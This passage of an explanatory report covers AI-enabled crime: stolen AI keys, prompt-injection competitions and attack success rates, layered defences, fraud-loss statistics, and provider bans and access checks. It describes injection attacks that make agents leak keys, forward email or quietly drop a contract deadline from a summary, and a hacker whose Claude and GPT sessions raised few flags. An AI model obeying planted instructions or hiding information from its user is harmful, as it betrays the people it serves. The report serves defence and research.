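In a later campaign, the criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, using a method that had already worked and adapting it slightly for each one. AI agents scouted and attacked in parallel, which helps explain the speed. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them lost anything. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed. According to Anthropic, the stolen keys came from its customers' systems, and the criminal never got into Anthropic's own systems.

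Anthropic calls this the clearest demonstration so far that criminals are deliberately targeting the companies and software that connect people to AI models. The damage also depended on what the testing system could access. If its keys had worked only for testing and had a low spending limit, the criminal would have gained much less from the same injection.

### What a stolen key is worth

A thief can sell a stolen API key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, or make their own activity look like the owner's. Using a stolen key can save a lot of money for an attacker who runs agents for hours or days at a time. Some suspected ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys when they found them, and the French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

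Companies accidentally leave keys in public code, phone apps, websites and chatbots, so criminals often don't have to break in to find one. Anthropic reports that thieves search these places constantly. They sell the keys they find to brokers, who often supply fraudulent resellers of AI access. The resellers use up one stolen key, then replace it with another.

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. In a similar scheme, malicious software stayed on victims' computers, so it could collect their new logins after they reset the old ones.

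Neither scheme needed prompt injection, and much of the crime against AI systems also uses conventional methods. Google has seen attackers increasingly target the software that connects models to other services. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several widely used software packages, including LiteLLM, which lets a program use models from many AI companies. The group planted software that stole passwords and cloud keys, then made money from them by working with extortion gangs.

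Google warned that the theft could also expose many companies' AI keys. Anthropic saw several attackers use prompt injection to steal keys from services that ran LiteLLM, so a company using LiteLLM could lose its keys in two unrelated ways.

AI agents also make some old tricks, such as fake add-ons, more dangerous. Users can extend the agent OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, and criminals have distributed malicious software disguised as skills. OpenClaw has extensive access to its user's computer, and a malicious skill can use that access too. OpenClaw's marketplace now scans every skill published there.

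### Browsers and inboxes

Security researchers have repeatedly shown that injections can work against assistants that browse the web. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that the security company LayerX got past the safeguards of several AI browsers in June, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. In July, four research teams compromised AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One attack was on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and another poisoned an agent's memory, the notes it keeps for later use. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, traces all four attacks to the same flaw.

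*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing prompt injection tools aimed at AI agents. In October, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions and were designed to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

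A hidden instruction in a phishing email is evidence only of an attempted attack. The best-documented criminal successes are thefts of keys from companies' automated systems, not from people's inboxes. Inbox attacks may fail more often, but they would also be harder to notice. A company may see an unexpected bill when someone uses its key, whereas a person whose assistant has quietly forwarded an email may never find out.

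### What the competitions found

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested attacks that the user wouldn't notice. They ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

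About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The more capable models weren't reliably safer. Scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to resistance to injection, and that relationship could have been due to chance.

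These figures overstate the danger in one way, because the competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually don't have this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that rely on a single message.

But the average success rate includes hopeless attempts, so it may understate what a careful attacker could do. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Suppose an attacker sends an email to 1,000 people who all use the same assistant. At a success rate of 0.5%, the attack would work on about five of the assistants. If the attacker had first found an email that worked half the time, it would work on about 500. The real figure would probably be lower, because the attacker would have to guess how the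 victims had set up their assistants.

Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Another group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These results suggest that the weakness comes from something the models have in common, probably the way developers train them to follow instructions.

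*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules. The success rate was 27.1% for instructions planted in documents and 5.7% for direct requests from the user. These can't be shares of all the attempts, because only about 3.4% of those succeeded, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than their size. The gap suggests that models were much better at resisting direct requests than planted instructions.

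### How often attacks work now

Attack success rates have fallen substantially for some models. In September 2026 Anthropic published results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from its competitions. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

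However, a model's score can change a lot when a benchmark gets new attacks. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. The rate for Opus 5 was 4.8% in the September results, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Part of the difference may be because the test now let an older model answer some of the requests that Anthropic's classifiers blocked.

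Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security. It also uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failed attempts. Gray Swan trained this attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. Anthropic ran the test with and without an extra filter that looks for planted instructions.

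| Model | Fixed benchmark: success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker: successful attempts, no filter | Trained attacker: successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios broken, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |

All the results in the table are for models that reason before answering. Fable 5.1 did best on the fixed benchmark but much worse than Opus 5 against the trained attacker. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did better than either against that attacker, with a rate of 0.3% even without the filter. A company that chose a model from the first column alone could pick the wrong one for a coding agent. The trained attacker had advantages that a criminal would lack, since it had practised on the test scenarios and could keep trying after a hundred failures.

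The results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success would be almost certain within 30 attempts. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to break than others, and repeated attempts didn't help much with those.

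The Decoder reports that browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. That is a large improvement, but the safeguards around the model seem to account for some of it. In September, Anthropic was testing newer models with browser attacks it had first developed against Opus 4.7, and found that these still succeeded without the additional safeguards.

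### Why providers don't call it solved

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. In an earlier Anthropic test, an adaptive attacker had a success rate of 1%, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described as a "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". An agent may read thousands of web pages and emails a day, and it can leak a password by obeying an instruction in just one of them.

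The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have improved since then, but a low attack success rate still isn't the kind of guarantee that security engineers look for. Even a rate of zero covers only the attacks in the test, and Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks have easily beaten defences that once had a measured attack success rate of 0%.

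### Limiting what a fooled model can do

If developers can't fully prevent a model from obeying planted instructions, they can still restrict what happens when it does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several universities, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and have ordinary software around it enforce the security rules. For example, an assistant that has no tool for sending email can't send an email, even if hidden text instructs it to.

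Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes how a small developer applied this idea to a product that lets an AI read and send email. The developer removed some tools, and the software blocks messages to certain addresses depending on where they appeared. A rule like this could block the theft in Anthropic's example if the attacker's address appeared only in the attacker's own email. Microsoft's FIDES is a more general system that controls how information from untrusted sources can affect an agent's actions. Neither approach depends on the model recognising an attack.

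Anthropic uses one filter to check material before the model acts on it and, in Claude Code, a second to check the model's actions and block dangerous ones. Anthropic says an attacker would have to defeat both independently. If each filter missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both. But an instruction that closely resembles the user's real task might fool both filters for the same reason, so more than 1% could get through.

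Asking the user to confirm an action works best when the action is rare and easy to understand, such as sending money to a new account. If an agent asks for permission fifty times a day, most people will presumably stop reading the requests. Users are also unlikely to catch an attack by checking the agent's logs afterwards, because they are long and complicated, as Dziemian and colleagues point out.

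Some attacks need very few permissions. An attacker could still make an assistant that can only read email leave a contract deadline out of its summary, and there would be no outgoing message to block or confirm. Tighter limits also make an assistant less useful. If it can write only to people its owner already knows, it can't answer a new customer.

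## Have losses risen because of AI?

Reported losses to online crime in the United States doubled between 2022 and 2025, as chatbots spread, but it isn't possible to tell from the official figures how much of the increase AI caused. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or 4.3% of the total (893 ÷ 20,877).

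### How a complaint becomes "AI related"

The public reports online crime to the FBI through the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, of which 22,364 (2.2%) were labelled "AI related". A complaint qualifies for the label if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts review complaints where appropriate and apply labels of this kind.

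This definition doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI. A person who paid into a fake fund that promised profits from an "AI trading robot" could presumably count, even if people ran the whole fraud by hand. Such cases could matter a lot, because investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million.

The label also misses cases, probably far more of them, because victims see only the messages they receive. They cannot tell if a scam worker used ChatGPT to translate a message, for example. All the scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT, yet only 2.7% of romance-fraud complaints to the FBI have the label.

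The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. If most of these organisations work as the insiders described, AI could have played some part in frauds that account for a third of all reported losses. But AI wouldn't necessarily have caused those losses, since many of these gangs were stealing large sums before they had chatbots.

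The FBI notes that AI-related investment losses are small compared with the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and concludes that many victims don't realise AI may be involved. The conclusion is probably right, but the gap doesn't prove it, because some of those frauds may not have involved AI.

Cryptocurrency appears in complaints that account for 54% of losses, but it is much easier to count than AI use because victims generally know how they paid. People aged 60 or over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Scammers may use AI less on older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect it.

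The $893 million also covers scams that used several different technologies. The FBI describes chat models that generate thousands of different conversations, cloned voices of relatives in distress, and fake videos of celebrities recommending investments. It doesn't break down the total by technology, so nobody can tell how much involved a general-purpose model. Fake videos may be over-represented, because victims can later learn that the celebrity never made the recommendation but have no similar way to learn that a model wrote an ordinary text message.

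The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment frauds, which involve large losses with or without AI, make up a much larger share of AI-related complaints than of all complaints, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes scams more profitable. Among romance frauds, the average loss was lower when the complaint mentioned AI (about $30,000, compared with $40,000). These comparisons are rough because the FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by crime type is incomplete. Each complaint is given a single type, so the breakdown should add up to the total, but it covers only 13,496 complaints and $799 million in losses, and the FBI doesn't explain the shortfall.

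The FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024, so the figures can't show whether AI-related losses are rising. Even a rise in 2026 would be hard to interpret, because people who hear more about AI scams will mention AI more often.

*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports a larger estimate, from the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025. The group's estimate for all online crime is about 7.1 times the FBI's total, to allow for victims who don't report. Multiplying $893 million by the same 7.1 gives the AI figure. That figure therefore has all the weaknesses of the label, and it assumes that victims who mention AI are as likely to report as everyone else.

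### Losses in three countries

Official figures from Australia and Singapore look very different from the American ones. The Australian figures come from *Targeting scams* (2026) by the National Anti-Scam Centre, which combines reports from five sources, including police and banks, and tries to remove duplicates. The Singaporean figures come from the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) and cover January to June of each year. Fraud makes up 85% of the American total, and other crimes make up the rest.

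| Year | United States | Australia | Singapore (first half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | A$3.1 billion | S$342 million |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | A$2.7 billion | S$309 million |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | A$2.0 billion | S$522 million |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | A$2.2 billion | S$500 million |
| 2026 | not yet available | not yet available | S$411 million |

American losses were already growing quickly before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, about 57% a year, and then grew by about 27% a year until 2025. In dollars, the average yearly increase was slightly larger after 2022, at about $3.5 billion compared with $3 billion before. Slower percentage growth doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because growth might have slowed even more without it.

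Some of the recent increase may come from people reporting more. Complaints rose by 17% in 2025, from 859,532 in 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*), while the average loss per complaint rose by only about 7%.

Scam losses in Australia rose by 7.8% in 2025 but were still 29.7% below their 2022 peak, according to *Continued action critical to combat fraud*, a statement by the country's consumer regulator, the ACCC. Losses to romance scams fell by 10.8% that year and losses to investment scams by 11.4%, although these scams depend most on conversation, where a chatbot should help most. Among Americans aged 60 or over, however, losses to romance fraud rose by 50% and losses to investment fraud by 92%.

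Scammers can use the same models whichever country they target, so most of this difference probably has other causes, such as bank rules, policing or reporting habits. Gangs may also have moved from Australian targets to American ones. If so, a fall in one country could hide an effect of AI that appears in another.

Singapore's police credit their own measures for much of the improvement there, including action against phone lines and websites that scammers use. But the fall could have other causes, just as rising losses could have causes other than AI. Losses to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or an executive to divert a company's payments, nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, to S$57.3 million. Better-written emails might explain some of that increase, but there were only 262 cases, so a few very large thefts could also explain it.

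If the speed-up view is right, attempts should grow faster than losses. Official figures are a poor test of this because most people don't report failed scams. Reports to Scamwatch, one of the Australian sources, suggest the opposite. Between 2024 and 2025, total reports fell by 20%, while reports of a financial loss rose by 26%. Scams may have become more convincing, or people may have stopped reporting the ones they ignored. The median loss fell from A$500 to A$400. Cheap automation could produce more victims with smaller losses, but so could banks that block large payments.

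### What the surveys asked

Surveys can include victims who never contact the authorities. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, had the research institute NORC survey 4,682 adults from a nationally representative panel between 13 March and 10 April 2026. The margin of error was 1.91 percentage points. Its *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that 91% had at some point encountered a cyberattack or an attempted digital scam, and that 17% had lost money, including 7% who got it back through their payment method. The median loss was $235.

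CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* presented these results in October as evidence that fraud was "skyrocketing due to artificial intelligence". However, the survey's list of scam types did not mention AI, and the most common type was an unexpected spam message from a stranger. CBS's support for the AI claim came from experts it interviewed.

The survey doesn't show that fraud is rising sharply either. A year earlier, 48% of Americans in the equivalent survey said they had encountered a digital scam, according to BGR's *Digital Fraud Is On The Rise*. For the increase to be real, more than four in ten adults would have had to encounter their first scam within a year. It is much more likely that the figure rose because the question was worded differently.

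The median loss of $235 also shows why total losses are a poor measure of some AI-assisted fraud. If chatbots allowed scammers to take $235 each from a million more Americans, and every victim reported it, the FBI's total would rise by only about 1%. An operation like the dating apps could therefore harm many people without noticeably changing national figures, which depend mostly on large investment frauds.

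Most victims probably don't report scams at all. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) describes a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, in which about one in ten American adults said a scammer had deceived them or someone in their household in 2025. The US has well over 100 million households, so that would mean roughly ten times as many affected households as complaints to the FBI. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) suggests that anonymity made people more willing to tell its researchers. If the share of victims who complain to the FBI rose from 8% to 9%, complaints would increase by an eighth even if the number of victims stayed the same.

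### How to find out

To separate AI's effect on losses from the effects of other changes since 2022, researchers need to compare victims or gangs that AI affected to different degrees.

One such comparison is between languages. English is widely spoken in all three countries in the table, and scammers had plenty of English scripts before chatbots. Models should make a bigger difference in languages that few scammers knew, such as Finnish or Hungarian. To use invented numbers, if losses rose by 60% among speakers of these languages and by 20% among English speakers over the same years, the extra 40 percentage points would be evidence that AI had removed a language barrier. This would hold only if the countries had similar banking rules and counted fraud in similar ways.

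Researchers would still have to allow for older translation software and check where the gangs had worked before. A gang that used a model to switch from British victims to Finnish ones would raise losses in Finland without necessarily stealing more overall.

The time that workers spend on each victim would show more directly whether AI saves labour. Investigators could use the timestamps of messages on seized phones to estimate how many hours of work went into each victim who paid. If those hours halved and the gang's income doubled, labour had probably been limiting its income. If income stayed the same, the gang may have cut its staff or reached another limit, such as how much money it could launder.

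The best evidence would be a gang's own records from before and after it adopted AI, alongside those of similar gangs that hadn't yet adopted it. Suppose a gang had 20 paying victims a month before it started using a model and 26 afterwards, while gangs without AI went from 20 to 23 over the same period. The model would seem to account for about three of the six additional victims. With only a few gangs, chance could easily produce a gap that small. Ambitious gangs may also adopt AI first, and they might have grown faster anyway, so researchers would need several months of records from before the change to check whether the gangs had been growing at the same rate.

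Some of these records exist, including those the Poipet network kept with ChatGPT and those Koorimannil smuggled out. Police who raid a compound may find its accounts and staff lists, but these don't necessarily show when the workers began using a model. AI companies can often date a gang's first requests, but usually can't see how much money it made. If police and AI companies matched their records for the same gangs, they could compare income before and after those first requests.

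## Can providers and governments contain it?

AI companies can make misuse slower and riskier, and so far they seem to have kept most criminals away from their strongest models. But they can't keep AI out of fraud and propaganda, because older models are good enough for that work and anyone can download some of them. Banks, phone networks and app stores can still prevent many of the losses.

### What providers can see

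A scam centre that does its office work with a chatbot reveals details to the chatbot's provider that police would probably have to raid the building to learn. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that one centre, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to organise its schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. Some of its workers also asked about the penalties for online fraud.

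Companies learn more when they share what they see. A lead from WhatsApp started the Poipet investigation, and OpenAI then banned the network's accounts and passed further signs of its activity to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic published details of an influence operation, which allowed OpenAI to link the operation to people OpenAI had caught a year earlier. OpenAI has also joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance to share what it learns about fraud.

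Providers can also limit who uses their strongest models. Anthropic found no scams, influence operations or intrusions that used its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. Limited access may be the main reason for Mythos, since only about 40 organisations were receiving Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Fable is a better test of safeguards because the public can use it, but Anthropic released it only in June.

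### Using ChatGPT to spot scams

OpenAI has estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. The estimate seems to come from Jack Stubbs, one of its investigators. *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, an OpenAI newsletter from September 2025, reports his figure of about 15 million messages a month in which people check for scams. He also estimated that three people used ChatGPT to protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it.

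OpenAI does not explain how it made the estimate, and it describes the ratio inconsistently. The newsletter compares people with attempts, while OpenAI's summary of a public event compares interactions with attempts. If each of the 15 million messages counts as one check, the ratio implies about five million attempted misuses a month.

The checks are probably much easier to count than the misuse. Someone who pastes in a suspicious text usually asks whether it is a scam, but a scammer who wants a translation has no reason to explain what it is for. OpenAI is therefore likely to miss a larger share of scammers' requests than of checks, which would make the true ratio of checks to misuse lower.

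Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show whether ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. A scammer can use it to translate a message once and send that message to 10,000 people, while asking it whether a message is a scam usually protects one person, who was already suspicious. Victims of romance-baiting scams may never ask, because they trust the person they are talking to.

Older people are also less likely to use AI to help spot scams. In a survey of 1,034 American adults that the newsletter cites, 16% of older people had done so, compared with 36% of all adults. But 64% of older people said they would be likely to use a free, simple tool, almost the same share as for all adults, so teaching them how to use one might help.

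### What happens after a ban

People whose accounts are banned often come back. OpenAI exposed a Russian influence operation called Stop News in October 2024, and a year later reported banning more of the operation's accounts. The operators were still writing for the same fake news outlets, but asked ChatGPT for fewer images and used it to write prompts for another company's video generator. Their main account on X had only 172 followers, although one of their TikTok videos had 63,300 views.

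A gang can sometimes keep its victims after a ban. When WhatsApp removed a Cambodian gang's fake investment groups, the gang told its targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return, but some criminals can get round them. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies ran an automated system for opening verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. The same criminal also used fake websites to trick people into completing genuine identity checks, then took over their verified sessions.

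A ban by one AI company also leaves every other company's models available. A Chinese-language phishing group that OpenAI banned had already used ChatGPT to research what it could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. C4ADS (2026) found that CloudSeven, the software for monitoring scam workers, used more than 20 American, Chinese and French models. If one provider cut off a product like this, its makers could presumably switch to another provider's models.

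Using models from several companies also hides the full operation from each provider. In the Stop News case, OpenAI could read the video scripts but couldn't confirm which company's model had produced the videos. Companies need to share what they find to reconstruct such operations.

Police have similar problems with other criminal services. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) compares taking these services down to mowing a lawn. In May 2024, an international police operation disrupted Bumblebee, a program that installs other malicious software. It was back by October, and police disrupted it again in May 2025. But each disruption forces criminals to spend time rebuilding and makes them more suspicious of each other.

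How much a ban slows a gang down depends on how soon the provider finds the gang again. Suppose a gang needs two days to set up new accounts. If the provider catches it after every two weeks of work, the gang loses an eighth of its time (2 ÷ 16). If the gang can work for six months between bans, it loses only about 1%.

### How long does a restriction last?

Providers can't ban anyone from an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people can also remove such a model's safeguards and that the developer can't withdraw it after release. Openness has benefits too. For example, a hospital could run a model without sending patients' data to an AI company.

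Safeguards on the leading open-weight models are also weak to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

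Open-weight models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the best of them, GLM-5.3, scored about as well in cyber ability as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so their estimates don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

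If Epoch AI's estimate holds, restricting a new model gives defenders about half a year to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable hacking model for defenders, to selected customers on 5 November 2026. On that estimate, an open-weight model would match it in May or early June 2027.

AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.6 times in six and a half months, so attackers using open-weight models that far behind would be limited to much shorter tasks than defenders using the best closed models. Defenders would keep that lead only if the restriction were repeated for each new model.

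Defenders have to use the time to repair their software. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla began fixing them soon after OpenAI reported them.

But a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Computers remain exposed until they get the update, and organisations that install updates late lose much of the benefit of restricted release.

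Uren thinks that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on improving security. He describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, even though his instructions were vague and he left his real name on a server. The hacker claimed to have permission for the work, and the two models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer.

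That is a good argument against relying on safeguards to stop ordinary hacking, but a weaker one against restricting the strongest models, since a delay is valuable even if criminals eventually get the same abilities. The restrictions may also lengthen the delay, since Fable's safeguards hampered Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) when it tried to copy the model's hacking abilities.

A six-month delay matters much less for scams. Medium-sized open-weight models could already run simulated romance scams far more cheaply than human workers, and a gang has little use for the best hacking model when the scam relies on everyday conversation.

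### Access for people who prove who they are

Strict safeguards also hinder the people who protect computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models were often refusing requests from many of them. Anthropic and OpenAI now let security professionals prove their identity and apply for versions with fewer restrictions.

| Access level | Who can apply | What it is for |
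|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software and checking flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
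| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Most defensive work, using general-purpose models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced security research and testing, using specialised models |

In its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks individuals for government-issued photo identification and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their registration details and a description of their security work. A firm applying for Red Team Access must also provide evidence of its expertise, such as a testing accreditation, and confirm that it does background checks. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. It reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

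Anthropic generally requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, and it prohibits extortion and election interference at every level. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived API keys, which should make stolen credentials less useful.

OpenAI also combines identity checks with monitoring and legal declarations about how customers will use its models. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) required individual users to have hardware security keys from September, so that a thief who stole only a user's password could not log in.

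The two Daybreak levels differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as getting past a login system. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Someone who used a false identity to get into Red would therefore gain far more help with the most dangerous work than someone who got into Blue.

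An identity check can't show what a person will do after passing it. One member of the Changsha hacking group had been an intern at a security company, so a relevant job doesn't guarantee good intentions. Anthropic also reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Providers therefore have to keep monitoring approved users and be able to remove them.

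The checks can also exclude honest people. Independent researchers, however skilled, can't apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access. A small hospital may have nobody who knows how to use a hacking model. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Such support could matter as much as the restriction, since a six-month lead doesn't help an organisation that can't act on it.

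Anthropic has also begun asking some ordinary users for identification, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. Checking every user would make it harder for banned scammers to return. But scam compounds already buy other people's identities, and hundreds of millions of honest users would have to hand over their documents.

### What banks, phone networks and platforms can do

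An AI company may see a scammer ask for help with a message demanding money, but it can't stop the victim's transfer. A bank can, even if it doesn't know that a model wrote the message. The victim's bank can see that a customer is sending an unusually large sum to a new account, and the receiving bank can see that the account has begun collecting payments from strangers.

Banks also have more reason to act when they share the losses. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost, so a bank that lets criminals open accounts bears part of the loss. The rule doesn't cover cryptocurrency payments. In the United States, complaints involving cryptocurrency account for more than half of reported losses.

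A victim of a romance-baiting scam may insist on paying even after the bank warns them. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets police order banks to restrict such a person's transactions for up to 30 days. This seriously limits what people may do with their own money, but it gives relatives and police time to convince the victim that they are being scammed.

Phone networks can block numbers and filter bulk texts without knowing who or what wrote the messages. Some criminals avoid the filters with an SMS blaster, a device that imitates a phone mast and sends texts directly to nearby phones. However, somebody has to carry the device around. Uren reports that a British court sentenced the organiser of one London scheme to 48 months in prison. He had persuaded another man to drive around the city with a blaster to pay off gambling debts.

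Dating platforms can notice more easily than AI companies when one fake persona is courting dozens of people at once. They can look for accounts that contact hundreds of people or reuse someone else's photographs. They can also require live video checks, though the face-swapping software that scam compounds use may defeat some of them.

None of this helps when the platform is itself fraudulent, as with the dating apps that used Claude. In that case, the app stores and payment companies were the outsiders best placed to act. The studio hid its outside payment feature while stores reviewed the apps, so a store might have found the feature by checking the apps again after release and reading customers' complaints.

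App stores can also make it harder for a banned studio to return under another name. Uren reports that from September 2026, Android apps on Google Play and six other stores had to come from verified developers, with a worldwide extension planned for 2027. A studio with a registered company could still pass this check but would find it harder to keep opening new accounts.

### The law in December 2026

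Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. A dating app like the studio's would break this rule if it operated in the EU. But the rule covers AI systems that interact directly with people, so it probably doesn't apply when a scam worker pastes a model's replies into a chat. Publishers must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A fake news site could falsely claim this exception.

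The Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, must also test their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. These duties don't make a provider responsible for every scam that uses its model, and they may not cover a small model that is good enough for romance scams.

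In the United States, fraud is illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since April 2024 bans impersonating businesses and government agencies, including the police. The Federal Communications Commission decided in February 2024 that existing limits on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices, so most such calls need the recipient's consent. A California law in force since July 2019 bans passing off a bot as human in order to sell people something or influence their vote. That seems to describe the dating apps closely, if any of their American customers lived in California.

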